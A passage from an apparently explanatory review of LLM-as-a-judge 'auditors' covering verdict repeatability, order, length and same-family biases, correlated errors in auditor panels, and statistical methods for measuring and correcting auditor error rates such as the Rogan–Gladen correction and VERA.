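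Some verdicts change even when nothing else does. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two auditors contradicted their own earlier verdicts on some items, although the model version was the same and the setting was the most repeatable one. A fair test has to subtract this noise. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and each altered prompt once, then calculated

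E = CR − RR

CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repetition, and RR is the share that stay the same after the alteration. The excess, E, is CR minus RR, so an auditor that keeps 91% of its verdicts on repetition and 85% after the alteration has an E of 6 points. Subtracting RR from CR, rather than from 100%, matters for recent models too, because Claude Haiku 5.5 kept only 90.7% of its verdicts when given the same pairs of everyday answers again.

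### The choice of model

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gave 21 models the same three sets of answer pairs. The models' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chat answers, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences move a model several places, but a good rank on one kind of work is still weak evidence about another.

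The most effective prompt design also depends heavily on the model, as Biskupski and Kleber found when they combined 37 models with five prompt designs. A developer who changes the model should therefore test the prompt again.

The form of the output can also matter. Lukassen and colleagues studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without an explanation. A typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as an ordinary 2026 auditor. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond what noise would explain, while two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 in 100. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the missing explanation or something else caused the difference.

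### Larger and newer auditors

If a system's benchmark score changes after its developer replaces the auditor, the new auditor may be more accurate, or it may just have different biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compares two kinds of auditor upgrade. The first is to larger models within the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 to 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The second is to newer releases from the company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. The paper uses two models from other families, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, as references.

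The auditors worked on 419 deliberately tricky pairs from LLMBar, 894 pairs on broad topics from PandaLM, 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, and 200 single answers to technical questions from Judge's Verdict. These are some of their accuracies:

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
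| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next larger or newer one using McNemar's test, which takes only the items that one auditor gets right and the other gets wrong and measures whether the split is too uneven to be chance. Of the 18 comparisons across the three sets of pairs, only two showed a reliable gain after correction for multiple testing, both for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar and also improved on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points on any set of pairs. The apparent declines from Qwen3 1.7B to 32B on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict could be due to chance.

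The researchers conclude that an auditor's reliability depends on the work it grades as well as its general ability. One possible reason is that some datasets leave more room for improvement than others. The smallest Qwen3 model did slightly worse than guessing on LLMBar but already matched the largest on PandaLM. MiniMax's training was aimed at agents, so its later releases may have gained skills that these datasets don't test. The study can't confirm this because the releases differ in many ways at once, and it could also have missed small gains.

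Better auditors were less affected by the order of the answers, but it still changed some of their verdicts. On LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts from the MiniMax models. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, was at the top of that range.

### The order of the candidates

The standard test for order effects runs each comparison twice, once with each answer first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case where the auditor prefers a different answer after the swap.

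A flip can come from indecision as well as from a habit of choosing, say, the first answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, give a way to tell the two apart when flips are very common. Suppose an auditor ignores order and chooses its preferred answer with probability p each time. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 0.5, so a higher flip rate means that order matters. An auditor that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q flips with probability

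q² + (1 − q)²

Google's Gemma 2 flipped its verdict on 78.8% of pairs. A model that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would flip at about the same rate. The average for the four older open-weight families in the study was 55.4%.

Newer auditors do much better on this test. Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of at most 6 verdicts per 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models.

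Swapping the order of the answers is still a necessary test. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, and found a gap of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4. The gap was 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, even though it nearly always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on those chat answers. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, swapping the order changed its verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the one shown first both times in just one. The prompts and tasks both differed, so a developer can't rely on a figure from someone else's test.

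The usual remedy is to run the auditor on each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict flips. This cancels a pure bias toward one position, but it doubles the number of runs and discards any real preference the auditor had on the pairs that flipped.

### Length, tone and citations

To test whether style affects an auditor's verdict, a researcher rewrites one answer while trying to keep its content the same. The rewrite might add padding, an angry tone or an invented citation. If the researcher pads only the worse answer, an auditor biased against padding will look fair, or even unusually accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore tried each change on both the better and the worse answer.

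GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five 2026 auditors penalised padding and too often decided against the better answer once it was longer. Tone and invented citations influenced the new auditors about as much as the old ones. On maths and science questions, padding and changes of tone reduced the 2026 auditors' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

Some of those changed verdicts may be reasonable. Both answers to each question were correct, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo may have made the answers less clear when it wrote the padded and emotional versions. An auditor also has some reason to mark down an answer with an implausible source.

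Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation, less than 0.011, between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 models. The two results are compatible because an ordinary long answer often contains more information than a short one, while padding adds only words.

### Kinship between auditor and audited model

Self-attribution bias depends on the conversation presenting the work as the auditor's own, but an auditor can also favour answers from its own model family in a fresh context with the author's name removed. This second bias is hard to measure, since a Qwen auditor might favour Qwen's answers simply because they are better.

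Awuni and colleagues got around this by keeping the audited family fixed and comparing auditors. They used four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family's auditor judged every pairing of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. If P(j, f) is the average support that auditor family j gives to answers from family f, the same-family advantage is

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other families j

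The Qwen auditor gave Qwen's answers 0.620 of the available support, and the other three auditors gave them an average of 0.544, a 7.6-point advantage. Yi's advantage was also 7.6 points (0.497 against 0.421). A simpler comparison, between an auditor's support for its own family and its support for the other families, gives 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

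All four families showed an advantage, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human preferences did not reduce it. The auditors predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this shrank the advantage by 61%. Familiarity is therefore a plausible cause, though the same qualities can make text both familiar and good. When one auditor in a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

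*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar preference in medicine. Auditors that ranked eight answers to clinical questions put their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than auditors from other families did. The figure includes the auditor's own answers, so it can't separate a preference for the family's answers from a preference for the auditor's own. Seven of the eight auditors still favoured their own answers when they ranked on overall quality without a rubric.

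Choosing an auditor from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different families can still resemble each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this resemblance with a score similar to Cohen's kappa. It uses the probabilities two models give to each option on multiple-choice questions to calculate how often they would choose the same one, then compares that with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies.

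Nine auditors then marked other models' free-text answers to the same questions, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this can happen without favouritism, because an auditor that shares a model's false belief will mark the false answer as correct.

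### The arithmetic of shared errors

A panel of auditors can correct one member's mistake only if the others don't make it too. If three auditors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, then by the earlier formula for majority voting, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If all three always erred on the same claims, the majority verdict would be right 80% of the time, no better than one auditor's.

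Most panels lie in between. The error correlation ρ is 0 when one auditor's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 when they always coincide. If every pair of auditors has the same correlation, the variance of the average of n votes is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent votes. The panel therefore carries the information of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. Five auditors at ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. However many more join, the number can never pass 1/ρ, which here is 2.

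This formula describes the average of the votes, not how often the majority is right. For the majority, Yang and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, in which the auditors' chance of being right, q, varies from item to item. It follows a beta distribution with parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is the average accuracy. When ρ is high, q is close to 0 on some items and close to 1 on the rest, so an extra vote rarely changes anything. For the three auditors above, with ρ = 0.5, the model gives a majority accuracy of 81.6% instead of 89.6%.

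### How similar are different models' errors?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task close to citation checking. The models had to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate of unanimous mistakes would have been about 0.02%.

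The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the majority 77.7%, but identifying that member required an answer key. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so disagreeing with the human majority is not always a mistake. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent auditors.

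Coming from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how similar two models were. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

More capable auditors may share even more of their errors. Goel and colleagues observed this trend among earlier models, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of much newer ones were highly correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were about 92% accurate on pairs of answers from RewardBench, with an error correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent auditors, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority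 vote was right 68.0% of the time, less than the three models' average of 71%.

Part of that correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key, because accurate auditors would all be marked wrong on those items. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and the correlation hardly changed, but they measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, which wouldn't necessarily reveal a bad label.

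Mixing strong and weak auditors made their errors more independent. The average correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight one was 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority accuracy on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% of the three strongest models, so more independent errors don't always make up for lower accuracy.

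### Isolated copies of one model

Five isolated auditors running on the same model have separate contexts but the same training. To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues ran one model several times on the same prompt, with the randomness turned up, and took the majority vote of this "jury". On LLMBar, the error correlation between runs was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

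The last two rows of this table apply the formula to five runs of one model:

| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
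| Five runs of a MiniMax model | Yang and colleagues | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Five runs of a Qwen3 model | Yang and colleagues | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |

The tasks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But agreement among five copies of one model is only slightly better evidence than one copy's verdict, and for Qwen3 it is hardly better at all. If the model tends to misread "312 people were screened" as an enrolment figure, isolated copies will probably all pass the claim.

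These correlations come from copies that received the same prompt and the same material. A developer could instead have one copy open the paper, another look up the trial's registry entry, and a program compare the two numbers. The copies would then fail together less often if their mistakes come from the evidence they see, but not if they all misunderstand the question in the same way. None of these studies measured how much dividing the work this way helps.

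The other option is to use different models, but this doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

### Debate between auditors

In a debate, auditors see each other's arguments and can change their verdicts. Yang and colleagues paired models on LLMBar for up to three rounds of rebuttal, which produced the largest changes in their study. When Qwen3 1.7B debated one of three much stronger models, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 gained 24 points and finished at 89.7%. Pairs from the same family and pairs of strong models gained 0.5 to 5 points.

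GLM-5.1, the stronger auditor, was right on 90.0% of the same pairs when used alone, so debating with Qwen3 4B did not improve accuracy. Qwen3 4B may simply have switched to GLM-5.1's verdicts.

The gains may not even come from the arguments. When the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. A weak model that often formats its first reply badly would therefore start with an artificially low score and appear to improve once it produced a readable reply. Yang and colleagues kept the verdicts from each round but not the models' replies or a record of which verdicts the software couldn't read, so they can't tell how often this happened.

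## How is an auditor's error rate measured and corrected for?

An auditor's error rate depends on its model, its prompt and the work it grades, so a developer has to measure it on the kind of work the auditor will check.

### Measuring the errors

To measure an auditor's error rate, the developer first needs test cases from the auditor's intended use. If the auditor will check citations in medical reports, the developer should sample claims at random from those reports. The sample has to include claims the auditor passed, because those contain the errors it missed. A model that monitors its own work should be tested on newly produced examples, since fixed ones can hide its bias.

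People who know the subject then label each claim with the source open. They shouldn't see the auditor's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended items that don't exist in a catalogue, used a labelling form that displayed the verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this pulls the labels towards the verdict, which would make the auditor look more accurate than it is.

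The developer compares the verdicts with the labels and counts misses and false alarms separately, because they can cancel out in the overall rate. The auditor in the catalogue study made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but its overall rate was only 4 percentage points off.

Measuring how often an auditor misses faults takes a large sample when faults are rare. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 unsupported ones. An auditor that catches 8 of them has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could be from about 44% to 97%. Planting extra faults gives a more precise figure, but only for faults like the planted ones.

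The developer should repeat the measurement after changing the auditor's model or prompt, and whenever the audited models or their tasks change. Even an unchanged auditor can get worse. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter auditor to flag critical cases in a company's private data. It caught 85.8% of them in a set from an earlier period and 65.7% in a later set, where the proportion of critical cases was also very different.

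### When experts disagree

Errors in the experts' labels can badly distort an auditor's measured error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the auditor catches 40 of them, so its true recall is 80%. Suppose the experts also mislabel 19 of the 950 sound claims, or 2%, as unsupported. If the auditor flags 2 of those 19, its measured recall is 42 of 69, or 61%.

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If one expert misread the paper, the experts can settle it by looking at the passage together. If they disagree about whether a paper with 213 patients supports "about 200 patients", the instructions are probably too vague, and the developer should rewrite them and have the experts label the claims again.

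Some disagreements remain because both answers are defensible. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) note this about comparisons between answers. In these cases, a majority vote would count the auditor as wrong for agreeing with a reasonable minority. It is more informative to calculate the error rates without the contested claims, then recalculate them under each reading to see how much the choice of reading changes them.

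For graded scores, researchers often combine experts' opinions. In RAND's comparison of auditors, Dev and colleagues averaged three biologists' grades on one benchmark. On a benchmark of harmful answers, they summed three people's yes-or-no labels into a score from 0 to 3, which preserves some of the disagreement. On a third benchmark, only one expert graded each case, so they couldn't measure how often experts would have disagreed.

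### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 5% of claims are unsupported, and that an auditor catches 80% of these and clears 90% of the sound claims. On 1,000 claims, it would produce these results:

| | Auditor flags | Auditor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The auditor judges most sound claims and most unsupported claims correctly, but sound claims outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1, so even a 10% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

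A person who reads the 135 flagged claims will still find 40 of the 50 unsupported ones, and only 1.2% of the claims the auditor passed are unsupported. The auditor is therefore useful for choosing what a person should check. But software that deleted every flagged claim would remove more than two sound claims for each unsupported one.

A test set with equal numbers of sound and unsupported claims would hide this problem. With 100 of each, the same auditor would raise 80 correct flags and 10 false alarms, so 89% of its flags would be correct.

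### Correcting an observed rate

The auditor flags 13.5% of the claims in the table, although only 5% are unsupported. If a developer knows how often the auditor errs in each direction, the true rate can be recovered from the observed one. Two terms are needed. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of sound claims that the auditor passes. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

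observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the auditor in the table, this correction turns the 13.5% of claims flagged back into the 5% that are unsupported. If the same auditor flagged 20% of the claims in another set of reports, the estimate would be (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or about 14%. The correction estimates the share of claims that are unsupported, but it doesn't identify them or make any single verdict more accurate.

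The raw rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that misses and false alarms balance at one true rate of unsupported claims, which is one-third for this auditor. The auditor flags too many claims when the true rate is below one-third and too few when it is above. If 60% of claims were unsupported, it would flag only 52%.

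The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled claims, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate θ as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n claims, s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ unsupported claims, and c is the specificity measured on m₀ sound ones. (Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers instead of faulty ones, but the mathematics is the same.)

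Suppose the auditor flags 20% of 1,000 claims, and the developer has labels for 100 other sound claims and 100 other unsound ones. With a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of unsound claims runs from about 5% to 22%. Running the auditor on more claims would barely narrow the interval, because nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity. Labelling more sound claims would help most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten claims of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

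In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, partly because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. Their method assumes that people agree on the labels or have resolved their disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. A model classified 65,704 pairs of items from the reviews as similar or not. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by varying these error rates as well as the sample of papers. They state their main assumption, that the model's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

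### When the correction fails

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, which Mohammadi used for his support desk. The auditor in the example has a J of 0.7, so an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 1.4 points in the corrected rate. With a J of 0.1, it would become 10 points. When J is zero, the auditor flags sound and unsupported claims equally often, so its flags contain no information about the true rate. The tool-using auditors in AJ-Bench had an average J of 0.45 to 0.50, so the correction would roughly double any error in their observed rates.

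The estimate can be negative when the auditor flags fewer claims than its estimated false-alarm rate would produce if every claim were sound. For one dataset in the catalogue study, the researchers had only 3 labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero, which gives a possible rate but doesn't fix the error estimates behind it.

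The correction also fails if the auditor's error rates differ between the labelled sample and actual use. Suppose the auditor cleared 90% of sound claims in the sample, but new reports are harder to read and it clears only 85%. If 5% of the new claims are unsupported, the auditor will flag 18.25% of all the new claims. The correction, still using 90%, will estimate that nearly 12% are unsupported.

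Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of cases changes, such as when a higher share of claims is unsupported, provided the auditor's verdicts depend only on whether each case is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition fails if some models' errors are harder to detect than others'.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the academic benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate on biology. With Mistral Large as the auditor, he got these estimates of its lead:

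| Method | Estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The auditor's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and applying the same correction to both models made the error much larger. Measuring the auditor's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

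PPI++ instead starts with the average human label in a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it according to how the auditor's average on that sample differs from its average on the remaining answers. The adjustment shrinks when the auditor is unreliable, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. The estimate was in the right direction but three times too large, and its interval excluded the true value.

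Measuring J for each model would have warned a developer about the biology results, but not about the mathematics results. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends publishing the auditor's sensitivity, specificity and J for each audited model, and making weaker claims when these look poor.

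### Estimating bias and performance together

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute propose fitting a single statistical model to the grades from people and auditors. In *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the basic version for comparing two language models, A and B, is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the auditor and −1 for a person, and the model variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. The result, φ, is a position on a continuous scale of quality, which cutpoints divide into grades from 1 to 10. On this scale, the auditor and the person differ by 2β₁, and A and B differ by 2β₂. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each β and narrows it as grades come in. The same approach works for pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes, according to the UK AI Security Institute's short summary, *LLM judges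 on trial*.

The researchers illustrate it with simulated grades for 50 questions that both A and B answer. The auditor grades more harshly than the person, but A is still better than B. Uniform harshness doesn't affect the comparison, because both models lose about the same amount. Bias against only one model would distort the comparison, so a fuller version adds a term for each pairing of grader and model. In another simulation, two auditors each seemed to favour the model from its own family, but the plausible ranges overlapped and the researchers concluded that they would need more data.

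With several experts, the method estimates how strict each one is and pulls the estimates for those with few grades towards the group's average. These estimates help explain disagreements. In one simulation, agreement across all the graders was worse than chance but rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, because the graders had differed mostly in how strictly they used the scale. If they had disagreed about particular answers, the rubric or the answers would have needed review.

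All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but not how well it works on real audits. The method also needs human grades, and it will attribute a difference between those grades and the auditor's to the auditor's bias, even when the human graders are wrong.

### An auditor compared with people

Dev and colleagues compared an AI auditor with both experts and non-experts, because even experts make mistakes and many developers would otherwise hire non-experts. They measured error as the average distance from expert grades, as a percentage of the grading scale.

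They first tried five ways of prompting five models on four benchmarks, covering school essays, harmful answers, biology questions and an agent's attempts to order DNA. A single rubric in a single call usually worked best. On harmful answers, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the original rubric, 43.6% after a model rewrote the rubric, and 46.9% after a program optimised the prompt on synthetic examples. With the original rubric, the five models' errors ranged only from 9.8% to 14.6%, so the prompt mattered much more than the choice among these models.

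They then compared GPT-4.1 and the single rubric with two groups of non-experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the administrative assistants' 16%, a statistically significant difference. On biology, its error was 1.5 points lower than the research assistants' 14%, a difference that could be due to chance.

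The biology result depends on how the researchers adjusted for differences between graders. Without that adjustment, GPT-4.1's lead was 5.3 points and statistically significant. Three people are too few to settle the comparison, which Dev and colleagues describe as a small preliminary pilot. All the biology answers also came from one older model, Mistral-7B, so the auditor's error might differ on a newer model's answers. An average distance also doesn't separate grades that are too high from grades that are too low, so a developer would still have to measure misses and false alarms.

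### When there is no difference to find

An auditor that compares two answers may have to choose between equally good ones. Usami and colleagues tested the case where the answers are identical. The correct verdict is a tie, and they call any preference "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in darkness.

They took 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with preferred and rejected answers. For each task, the auditor compared the preferred answer with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length. The neutral instructions asked for the better answer, while the strict ones made a tie more likely:

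| Auditor and instructions | Preferences between identical answers | Chose the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

An auditor that always answered "tie" would have no dark current, but it could never identify the better answer. Qwen2.5-32B moved in that direction under the strict instructions, when its ties on pairs with a real difference rose from 1 to 67 out of 204. Usami and colleagues therefore require an auditor to have both a dark-current rate below 5% and a success rate of at least 75%, with allowance for sampling error.

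Zero preferences in 102 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%. The two preferences from gpt-oss-120b are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.0%. It therefore didn't pass the first test under neutral instructions, even though its observed rate was 2%. Failing the test doesn't show that its true rate is above 5%.

An auditor can also pass overall but be weak on one kind of task. On 485 further tasks, Qwen3.5-35B showed no dark current and passed both tests. But under the strict instructions, it chose the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) about following precise instructions. Ties count as failures, so the auditor didn't necessarily favour the worse answer in the other 96.

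Unusual inputs need their own test. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank ones. Pooling the two sets of results gives a dark-current rate of 67%, which doesn't describe its behaviour on either kind of input.

Identical answers are also easier to recognise than answers that differ in wording but not in quality. In the same early experiment, Usami and colleagues showed auditors 60 pairs of texts, each in both orders. The texts in a pair differed in wording but met the same checklist of requirements. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner every time, Qwen2.5-14B 99% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 26% of the time. In 58 of the 60 pairs, Llama chose the same position in both orders. Some of the other preferences may have been reasonable, because two texts can meet the same checklist without being equally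 good. The researchers could confirm that two versions of a short program were equivalent by checking every allowed input, and three other auditors called a tie on all 96 such pairs. The programs came from eight simple templates, so this result is weak evidence about essays or reports. The thresholds are working rules too. A developer who loses more from wrong choices than from ties might reasonably prefer the strict instructions.

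### How reliable is a single verdict?

Error rates describe an auditor's verdicts as a group, but a developer who can have people check only some of them also needs to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. The developer can ask the auditor how confident it is, or use the probability it assigns to the verdict it chose. Xu and colleagues instead use the auditor's internal activity just before it gives the verdict.

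Their method, VERA, starts with verdicts that people have marked as right or wrong. For each possible verdict c, such as "critical", it calculates

v_c = average activity when c was right − average activity when c was wrong

For a new case, VERA measures how closely the auditor's activity points in the direction v_c for the verdict it is about to give. A closer match suggests a more reliable verdict. VERA calculates a separate direction for each verdict because a single one could partly reflect the difference between "critical" and "non-critical" instead of between right and wrong. On the company's private task, separate directions raised the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.812 for the 8-billion-parameter auditor.

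The AUROC here is the chance that a correct verdict gets a higher reliability score than a wrong one. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen3 before any training for the task:

| Task and auditor | Stated confidence | Probability of the verdict | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private task, 8B | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.812 |
| Private task, 14B | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.831 |
| Chat answers, 8B | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.710 |
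| Chat answers, 14B | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.744 |

VERA's advantage over the verdict's probability nearly disappeared after the researchers trained the auditors for the work. The two then differed by at most 0.014, and on chat answers the probability was slightly better for the smaller auditor. A developer with a trained auditor may therefore get most of the benefit from the probability alone.

AUROC can be good even when the verdicts are bad. On the private task, VERA ranked the untrained 14-billion-parameter auditor's verdicts well, although the auditor gave nearly the same verdict in every case. The raw score isn't a probability of being right, so Xu and colleagues fit a curve to labelled verdicts to convert it into one. VERA therefore needs the same kind of human labels as the other methods, and new ones when the auditor changes.

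The published tests cover only Qwen3 models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests that use its private data. VERA also needs access to the auditor's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.
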